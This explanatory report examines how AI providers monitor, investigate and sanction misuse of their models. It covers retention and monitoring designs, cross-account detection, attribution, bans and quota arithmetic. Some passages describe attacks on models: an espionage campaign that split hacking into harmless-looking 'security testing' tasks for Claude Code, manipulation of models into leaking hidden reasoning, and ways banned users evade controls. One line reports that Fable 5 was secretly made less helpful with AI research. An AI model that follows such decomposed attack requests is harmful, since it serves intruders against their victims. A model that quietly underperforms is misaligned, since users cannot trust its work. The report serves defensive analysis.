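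Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists several objections that customers raised. A business that adds another "trusted data vendor" has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the clearance and training to read it, which Anthropic's reviewers lack.

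Thieves can also steal stored text, and courts can demand it, whatever the provider intends. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that a court in *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data.

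According to the same article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, also declined to run its verified tests on the model, to keep its private questions from being stored.

The wording of the rule has also changed since June. Under the original text, employees could read a conversation only if it was flagged "for potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. Under the current version, no staff can read conversations by default, but a flag for "potential harm" is given as one example of when they can. In June, Anthropic could keep a conversation beyond the 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation. Now an automated flag is enough. Anthropic may simply have described its existing practice more exactly, but a customer's lawyer would read the new text as giving the company more discretion.

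OpenAI did not adopt a similar policy. Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that its own policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

### OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI told its business customers that they could keep using its most advanced models with zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checks on individual interactions miss some serious risks, including users who coordinate across accounts and agents that keep acting after being told to stop. To address this, OpenAI was then testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers.

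The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. When it finds one, OpenAI receives a label giving the type of activity and its severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff don't see the conversation, even after it is flagged.

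OpenAI can still use the label to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can investigate using its own records and choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI in an appeal. For a legitimate customer, the quickest way to show it did nothing wrong may be to share the very text it bought the privacy guarantee to protect.

OpenAI makes one exception to the promise. Even when a customer has zero data retention, it keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. The system does not cover individual users, and the privacy settings on OpenAI's consumer ChatGPT plans, including the paid ones, did not change.

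OpenAI gave few technical details in August and planned to publish a white paper when the rollout began in September. The software has to decrypt conversations to look for attacks in them, and a customer may reasonably ask what stops the provider from copying them at that moment.

Sai Deep Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds infrastructure of this kind. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali names some technologies that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets the processor prove to an outsider which program it is running. With both, a customer could check that the software reading its conversations is the agreed monitor and that the monitor sends out only a label.

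Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its classifiers often to keep up with attackers, and after each change the customer's earlier check no longer applies to the program reading its data.

### Anthropic moves the data to its customers

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers. One group that took part was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the announcement as a retreat after pushback from businesses.

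Anthropic conceded more on who holds the data than on whether it is stored. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can now keep it in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Anthropic doesn't say how long the window is. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, while The Batch reports that the 30-day requirement remains.

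Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For these customers, Anthropic therefore went without the monitoring it had called essential in August. It may have judged that large, identifiable companies posed less risk than its other customers, or that it could not do without their business for another few months.

The public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer can collect from its cloud storage or feed into its existing security tools. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain neither prompts nor answers. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team then looks up the flagged transcripts, reviews them and reports back to Anthropic.

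This privacy has drawbacks for customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The customer also needs staff to review the alerts, and the researcher example above suggests that most of a security company's alerts could be false. Under the arrangement, customers also can't submit new batch jobs through Anthropic's API or start sessions in its service for running agents on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

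### The two designs compared

The table compares both systems with the June rule. The entries for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards apply to a customer that has chosen its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review, which Anthropic offers as separate options.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
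| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
| Who acts on it | Anthropic | The customer investigates and reports back | OpenAI can impose a restriction; the customer can investigate and appeal |
| What the provider's staff can't check | Little, once software has flagged a conversation | Whether the text supports the alert, and whether the customer reviewed it properly | Whether the text supports the alert, unless the customer shares it |

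Holding the key doesn't prevent Anthropic's software from reading a customer's data. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK*, a guide to its general system for customer-managed keys, has the customer give Anthropic's software permission to encrypt and decrypt with the key. The customer keeps control of the key, and the cloud company's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with it, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*. This makes secret access much harder, but any monitoring system that Anthropic operates still has to read the data somehow.

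Whether alerts should go to the customer depends on who is responsible for the misuse. If a thief has stolen a bank's API key, or one of the bank's agents has started breaking into systems, the bank wants to know and has the staff to respond. Alerting the bank is probably better than alerting Anthropic, which knows less about what the bank's employees are supposed to be doing. But if the customer is the attacker, alerting it reveals that the misuse has been detected. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the system only to organisations it considers eligible, and the big banks that helped design it are unlikely to be attackers.

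Misuse is harder to deal with when it happens through a downstream developer's product. Cognition, which sells automated software engineers built on models such as Claude, welcomed the arrangement because "customer data and identities never leave our side". But if one of Cognition's customers misuses the product, Cognition has to find the misuse, believe the alert and be willing to lose the customer. If the same person moved to another developer's product, Anthropic would have trouble recognising them because it would have neither a name nor any text to compare.

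Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what it will do if a customer ignores an alert. It could still suspend the customer, but without having seen the evidence. OpenAI kept a clearer power to intervene, but its staff will have to act based on a category and a severity rating. They can't read the conversation to check whether the user was, for example, a malware researcher.

Both companies also lose material they could learn from. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use conversations under its new system to train models or classifiers. Anthropic can still use expert advice and generated examples, as it did for its biology filter. But real traffic is the best evidence of what attackers are trying and which legitimate users a filter keeps flagging.

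Anthropic is even further removed from the traffic on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, where the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. An attacker who used one customer's stolen keys on Amazon's service and another's on Google's would leave part of the evidence with each company. The pattern would appear only if someone shared information between them.

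Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says it keeps no copy once the data has moved to the customer's storage. But in its API documentation, under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", Anthropic says it may keep flagged sessions for up to two years even where a customer has zero data retention. Read literally, that would include customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so any customer who depends on these promises has reason to ask Anthropic about the apparent discrepancy.

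### How well the monitoring works

Anthropic and OpenAI explain convincingly why finding some attacks requires looking across sessions, but neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August one gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Anthropic's report of the operation against 50 organisations shows that the company can detect some campaigns of this kind, but not how many others it missed.

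The Batch made a similar complaint about privacy in September. It said that neither company had explained how its software would read data the company said it couldn't see, published an independent audit of its design, or disclosed its criteria for identifying an attack. The newsletter is not wholly disinterested, since its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, which sells access to Claude. However, it discloses this connection, and its criticism applies equally to both companies. The lack of published criteria is a serious problem for a security firm that wants to know in advance whether its normal work will set off an alert.

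A provider could test detection without exposing any customer's conversations. An outside team could run simulated misuse campaigns from test accounts over several weeks, mixed in with ordinary-looking work, and the provider could count how many the monitor found and how long it took. Volunteers from security companies could do their usual jobs on other test accounts to show how often the monitor flags legitimate specialists. If the provider repeated the test with stored text available to the monitor for 30 days, for a week and not at all, customers could see how much storage improves detection.

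## Threat intelligence and the return of banned users

A monitoring system can flag an account without showing who is behind it or what other accounts they hold. If the provider closes only that account, the rest of the operation carries on. Large providers therefore employ threat intelligence teams to look for the operation's other accounts and, where they can, the person or group running them.

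### From one account to the actor behind it

An investigation can start with the provider's own software or with a tip. Security firms, email companies and governments see parts of an attack that an AI provider can't, such as the phishing messages or the malware on a victim's computer. Government agencies also publish warning signs. In a September 2026 advisory on Chinese companies that copy American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription.

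Investigators then look for details the suspicious account shares with other accounts, such as a payment card, device or network address. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by sending over 16 million requests through more than 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic based the accusation on matching network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax Ran 24,000 Fake Accounts*.

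Behaviour can connect accounts that share none of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of ordinary customers might write something similar, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Some actors reveal a lot about themselves. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose users asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret. In *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), OpenAI judged that a group of accounts probably originated in China, and noted that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. These are weaker clues, because many harmless people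 do both.

Naming an actor takes more evidence than banning one. To ban accounts, a provider only needs to show that they belong together and break its rules. To say who runs them, it has to match its own records with what others know. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published on 10 September, describes an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, because the operator's use of Russian, the targets and the methods matched public reporting on the group. It also warned that the skill shown in an attack is now a poor clue to who carried it out, since one person with an AI agent can run a campaign that used to need a team.

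### What follows a finding

Anthropic says that in every case in the September report, it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

Deciding when to ban an actor can be hard. An early ban protects the next victim but alerts the actor, possibly before investigators have found the other accounts. If investigators wait, they may find the whole network, but the attacks continue in the meantime.

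Investigators can also turn their findings into a detection rule, which software applies to all users' traffic. The rule might match a known server address, a recurring prompt or an unusual combination of signup details. It can catch the same actor under a new name as long as the actor keeps the old habits.

Rules based on small technical details can go out of date quickly. The operators in the Ukraine case used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders write them. That conclusion concerned software on victims' computers, not the monitoring of Claude accounts. But the same problem affects the indicators of compromise that providers often publish to warn others. These are details that reveal an actor's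 presence, such as file signatures and internet addresses, and they lose their value as soon as the actor replaces the files and addresses.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company disclosed the operation on 13 November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

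The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made only a few important decisions in each attack. The operators had presented their requests as legitimate security testing and split the work into tasks that looked harmless.

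Anthropic's public account did not explain what revealed the campaign. It also contained no indicators of compromise, and security researchers complained that other organisations could not use it to check their own systems. The September 2026 report did include such indicators.

Anthropic stopped the campaign on its own service within days, but it could not stop others from adopting the method. Ten months later, it wrote that the method had spread to every type of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can download agent frameworks that reproduce much of the software the attackers used to direct the model.

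### Biological research with an unclear purpose

Anthropic also reported in September that it had banned accounts whose research could have helped someone develop biological weapons. Its five case studies involved subjects such as bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and venom toxins, according to the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). The users were working scientists who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

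In May 2026, a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful as it passed through live animals. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Investigators could tell that the work was meant for a military research institute, which added to their concern, but a similar experiment can contribute to a vaccine. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

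Anthropic banned the accounts because missing a weapons programme could have such serious consequences. It could also close them for breaking its regional rules, whatever the users' intentions. The company named no scientist, institution or country, partly because it was unsure of the users' aims.

The case studies were among about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts that Anthropic found when it examined 30 days of activity. How many others the search missed is unknown. The word "blocked" also overstates what happened in some cases. McPhillips reports that one researcher outside the United States was using Claude for work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, so the ban probably came after the researcher had received some help.

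Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the report before publication, described the cases as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. His claim goes further than Anthropic's own conclusion. He wants companies to offer AI tools with this level of biological ability only to trusted researchers.

### A campaign to copy OpenAI's reasoning

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped a large distillation campaign. The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI's models write while working on a problem. The company keeps this reasoning hidden because it can reveal more about how to solve a task than the final answer does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text but did not break the company's encryption or reach stored conversations.

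*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a low level of activity began on 1 July and grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI's own post dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July, but its staff may have noticed the campaign then or found the first traces later in its records.

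On the two peak days, users averaged only four prompts each. A rate limit would not have stopped anyone at that level, and a rule that waits for several flags on one account would have missed many of them, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across accounts.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its signup checks, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. It said people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. But it was unsure whether all the activity was connected, and it published no evidence for the attribution, citing security reasons. In their advisory, the US agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. Their accusation makes OpenAI's claim more plausible but does not show who ran the July accounts.

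Besides bans, the agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the collected data less useful. A banned copier knows to open a new account, but may not notice slightly worse answers, although the agencies report that some copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying may not notice the change either. Anthropic had already apologised for secretly limiting Fable 5's help with AI research.

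### Warnings between companies

An actor banned by one company can start again with another that has no record of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is meant to help with this. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI.

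OpenAI told the Forum about the July campaign and said other companies' models had the same vulnerability. Johnson does not report when the warning reached other members, whether they found similar activity, or whether they banned anyone. The dates would matter because outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, and the public learned of the campaign only two months after it ended.

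The companies have disclosed too little about the agreement for outsiders to know how often members send warnings, whether the warnings identify particular accounts or only describe methods, or how much recipients check before acting on them. If members share account details and act on them without investigating themselves, a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose several services at once. A banned user would have little trouble moving to another provider if members share only general descriptions.

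The three US agencies want AI companies to exchange information about activity with cloud platforms and with aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one interface. A campaign spread across several of them might look small to each. The agencies made this one of their three immediate recommendations, which suggests they think too little information is shared now.

### How banned users come back

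The simplest way back is a new account. How much a ban achieves then depends on how quickly the provider finds an account and how quickly the misuser replaces it. If each account lasts *D* days before the provider bans it, and a replacement takes *R* days, the misuser has access for this share of the time:

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

Suppose the provider takes 21 days to find and ban an account, and the misuser needs one day to replace it. The misuser then has access 95% of the time. If the provider takes two days and a replacement takes seven, that falls to 22%.

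If someone has ten accounts and the provider finds each one separately on the faster schedule, at least one will be working about 92% of the time. If the provider bans all ten together and the misuser has to replace them together, the figure returns to 22%. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference is why investigators spend time on the links between accounts, and why OpenAI removes whole networks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026, describes its approach to copying campaigns. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands.

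Large ban counts are hard to interpret because they could mean either that the provider detects misuse well or that replacement accounts are easy to get. They also measure accounts rather than people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but doesn't say how many belonged to someone it had banned before.

OpenAI has tried to make replacement accounts harder to get. Around 2 November 2026, it began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Six days later, users complained on social media about a wave of bans, especially of shared accounts and accounts that had resold access. Some said they had neither shared an account nor resold access. OpenAI had not commented on the bans at the time, so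 the connection with the new limits was a guess.

### Resold access and regional rules

A banned user can also buy access from someone else. The US agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass customers' requests to American models through their own accounts. The provider sees the reseller's account, while the person who wrote the request may be in a country the provider doesn't serve. Some routes also remove details that would help identify that person. Banning the reseller cuts off all its customers, including any with harmless purposes, but a determined customer can buy from another reseller. According to the agencies, some copying operations switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them.

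A new rule in OpenAI's usage policies, which took effect on 20 November, requires resellers to get OpenAI's approval before providing access to its models, as 机器之心 reported before that date. Once OpenAI finds an unapproved reseller, it no longer has to prove what the reseller's customers were doing before it closes the account, though the rule does not make such resellers easier to find.

Anthropic restricts access by region and can close the accounts of customers who breach its Supported Region Policy. Because a company can open an office or rent a server abroad, Anthropic extended its restrictions in September 2025 to companies more than 50% owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. Ownership is harder to disguise than a network address, although a reseller can hide both. The scientists in the biology cases had got past the regional controls,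 which suggests the controls are more useful for justifying a ban than for keeping users out.

### Stolen credentials

A thief who uses a customer's key does not need an account. Anthropic's September report describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one of these keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking an earlier victim, a nonprofit.

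Revoking one key would have done little against these criminals, who could expect to find more. One of them had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Better checks on new customers would not have helped, because the stolen keys belonged to customers Anthropic had already accepted. The provider can monitor for unusual use and try to persuade customers to store their keys more safely.

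### Moving to another model

Some actors use several companies' models from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after OpenAI had acted against it. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could ban the operators again, but it had no control over their use of those video models.

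The companies accused of copying Claude also changed models quickly, although they stayed with the same provider. According to The Decoder, MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million requests, switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A detection rule that recognised only requests to the old model would have missed those sent to the new one.

A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. Johnson says the Kimi models are among several Chinese models that offer "good-enough performance" at little or no cost. Whether they are good enough for a misuser depends on the task. Switching may matter very little to someone producing spam but a lot to someone looking for new flaws in well-defended software.

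### Which controls withstand which adversaries

Ansari compared 20 controls on the use of AI models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. These include access control, regional restrictions and the power to suspend a running service. Two more could be ready within two or three years: logging which parts of a model each request activates, and using protected hardware to prove which model had run. Another two need further research, and Ansari calls the last, monitoring the power used by each request, speculative.

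Ansari then rated each control against 12 kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, a company that deploys the model, an end user, and someone who retrains the model or builds software around it. Some controls are irrelevant to some adversaries. The table lists the ratings for the six controls that matter most for keeping a banned user out.

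| Control | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account identity and request tracing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Access control for each deployment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Rate limits | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Regional restrictions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Output filters | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suspending a running service | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Ansari rates the 15 controls in commercial use across 119 cases in which a control applies to an adversary, judging the control adequate in 36, partly effective in 52 and inadequate in 31.

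The controls work against users of low or medium capability if the company deploying the model cooperates. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Retraining a model can remove its internal safeguards, but external controls, such as account checks, can remain if the model still runs on a provider's platform.

These ratings are judgements, and Ansari did not test the controls by attacking them. A second person rated seven of the 20 for readiness, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. Still, the general conclusion fits the cases above. The groups that worry providers most are also the best able to return. Most banned customers probably have neither a grey-market supplier nor a stock of stolen keys, so a ban may well be enough to stop them.

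### Whether delay is worth having

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that bans and other access controls do little to reduce overall misuse once people can get similar models elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that a provider can track use of a hosted model and cut people off. But other developers may publish models of similar ability, and a closed model can leak, or someone can copy it or independently build an equivalent. Its concern is criminals who attack thousands of targets and need only a few successes, so a weaker model may be enough for them.

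A ban can be useful even if the misuser eventually returns. Each replacement account takes time and money, and a misuser who switches to a weaker model may have to deal with more mistakes. If dangerous abilities take a few more months to spread, defenders have that time to fix software or prepare in other ways. OpenAI's stated aim against copiers is similarly modest. According to 新智元, it wants them to get less material, more slowly and at a higher price.

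Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. The method from the 2025 espionage campaign spread widely in less than a year, despite bans on its first known users. Distillation also shortens the delay. The US agencies say it has significantly reduced the time and money Chinese companies need to train an advanced model, and a model that copies a provider's abilities doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards.

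On the other hand, people keep going to considerable trouble to use hosted models. The operators of the July campaign used thousands of accounts, and the banned scientists disguised their location and purpose. They would have had little reason to do this if a freely available model had served them equally well. This is only indirect evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI can't see who gave up on their services and downloaded another model. The extra trouble also did not deter these particular users.

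OpenAI has published a more direct test of one defence, hiding a model's reasoning from customers. It trained copies of the same base model on either the exact hidden reasoning of an Astra-level model or the summaries and final answers that customers can see. The copies trained on the hidden reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, 新智元 reports, so hiding it seems to leave copiers with a weaker model. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Those figures cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and real copiers will look for others. They can also still train on the visible answers.

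Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, which have much stricter safeguards than its other models. This is another encouraging sign, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was generally available for only about two months of that period, so there was little time for misuse to develop or for investigators to find it.

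The value of delay also depends on the kind of misuse. Last year's abilities may be enough for an extortion gang trying thousands of poorly defended companies, so a ban that pushes it onto an older or weaker model may prevent few attacks. Delay may matter more in biology. According to Volz, Anthropic's tests last year indicated that its models could not yet give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, while its current ones can do more of the work. A banned researcher who had to use a model only as capable as last year's would lose much of that help, at least until open-weight models caught up.

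## Warnings, reduced quotas, suspensions and bans

Short of banning an account, Anthropic and OpenAI can end a single conversation, warn the user, slow the account down, remove some of its features or suspend it temporarily. Anthropic's revised rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, and OpenAI's followed on 20 November. Neither set of rules ties a particular offence to a particular sanction.

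### What the two policies leave open

If Anthropic suspects that a user "may have violated" its policy, it may warn them or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. It doesn't have to establish a violation or try milder measures first. The policy doesn't define any of these measures or specify how long a suspension lasts.

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules or get around the safeguards may lose access or "experience other penalties", which OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The user doesn't have to have broken a rule, so OpenAI could cut off a customer whose account has been stolen. Users can appeal. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified or new wording on copying models, children,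 high-stakes uses, national security and resellers, but no change to the penalties.

The companies have thresholds for acting on misuse but mostly keep them private. Anthropic's undated statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes software that tracks violations by each user and customer and takes automated action under rules the company keeps adjusting. Staff audit the software and decide borderline cases. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the thresholds, since misusers could then stay just below them, but the secrecy also means honest customers can't tell how close they are to the limit.

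The policies also differ on whether a blocked request counts against the user. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests it considers probably harmless, and says that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI's policy doesn't address the question, but its checks on GPT-5 did count flagged requests, and an organisation that kept sending them could lose access to the model.

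Even under Anthropic's wording, a long run of blocked requests may be evidence of an attempt to get around safeguards, which both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI separately forbids "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who probes either company's filters without permission therefore breaks its rules, even if the filters stop every request.

### From an ended chat to a closed account

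The mildest sanction is ending a single conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in August 2025, according to *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement. The user could still start a new chat.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the company will apply it only in extreme cases, and not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending the chat and does not explicitly mention bans for it, as Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) points out. However, the power to suspend or terminate access covers the whole policy, so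 the wording does not rule out a ban.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a 30 October post in which OpenAI said it was working on ways for ChatGPT to intervene, including by ending the conversation, when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. Ending a chat is only a minor inconvenience for a legitimate user, and for the same reason it hardly hinders a determined attacker, but it might interrupt someone who is talking themselves into violence.

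Warnings work on people who are willing to comply. A customer who didn't know the rule can stop, and a downstream developer can find out which of its users is responsible. But a warning also alerts a criminal group that the provider has noticed it. OpenAI usually gave organisations seven days after a warning about GPT-5, which is enough time for anyone who needs the model for only a week.

Anthropic lists "limit" separately from "throttle" without explaining the difference. Presumably throttling slows an account, while limiting removes something from it, such as a tool or a model. Anthropic's option to switch off computer use for suspicious accounts and the stricter refusals that OpenAI can turn on for riskier accounts would both be examples of limiting. These measures target misuse more precisely than a lower quota if the provider knows which feature the misuser depends on.

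A suspension blocks all use but leaves the account in place, so it suits cases still under review. An individual may barely notice a day's suspension, but it causes an outage for a company whose product runs on the model.

A ban terminates a user's access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. OpenAI has "a zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to help commit violence, so a user planning an attack is unlikely to get a warning first.

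Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and forbids anyone else from giving them access. Someone who lends a login to a banned colleague puts their own account at risk.

### How a reduced quota works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, which Anthropic's API uses. A token here is permission to send one request and has nothing to do with the pieces of text that a language model processes. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and refills at a steady rate of *r* tokens a minute until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty gets an error. An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore send at most this many requests in *t* minutes:

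*B* + *rt*

With *B* = 100 and *r* = 10, a user can make up to 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in an hour. If the provider cuts both numbers to a tenth, the limit falls to 70.

The bucket size limits sudden bursts, while the refill rate limits steady use. A provider that cut only the bucket size to 10 would still allow 610 requests in the hour, but one that cut only the refill rate to 1 would allow 160.

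A misuser whose quota is cut from 700 requests an hour to 70 can get back to 700 by using ten accounts. Anthropic's policy forbids using several accounts to get around its controls, but this helps only after Anthropic discovers that the accounts are connected. A misuser with thousands of accounts, like those behind the July 2026 copying campaign against OpenAI, might never reach even the reduced limit on any of them.

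How much a lower quota achieves against a single account depends on how many answers the misuser needs. Suppose someone wants 100,000 answers to train a competing model. On the original quota, one account could collect them in just under seven days, but on the reduced quota it would need more than 69. Spam is similar, because the sender's income depends on reaching a great many people, and so are most kinds of mass fraud. (A fraudster who spends a month deceiving one rich victim is an exception, and would hardly notice the lower quota.)

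Other misuse needs only one good answer, such as a working attack on a particular company, though getting it may take many attempts. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it allowed up to 200 attempts per forbidden request. Sending 200 requests takes 10 minutes on the original quota and a little over three hours on the reduced one. A reviewer could look at the account during those three hours, but if nobody does, the reduced quota only delays the answer.

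Throttling also affects legitimate customers unevenly. A limit of seventy requests an hour is plenty for a person typing questions, but it might make a coding agent useless, because an agent can send that many while working on a single task.

### A rule for choosing a sanction

The provider rarely knows whether an account belongs to a misuser, so it has to weigh the harm it might prevent by restricting the account against the harm it might do to an innocent user. The simple calculation below shows how, using hypothetical numbers.

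Let *p* be the probability that the account is being misused. A ban prevents harm worth 10 if it is, and costs the user 1 if it isn't. Throttling prevents half the harm at a fifth of the cost. The expected losses are then:

- doing nothing: 10*p*
- throttling: 5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)
- banning: 1 − *p*

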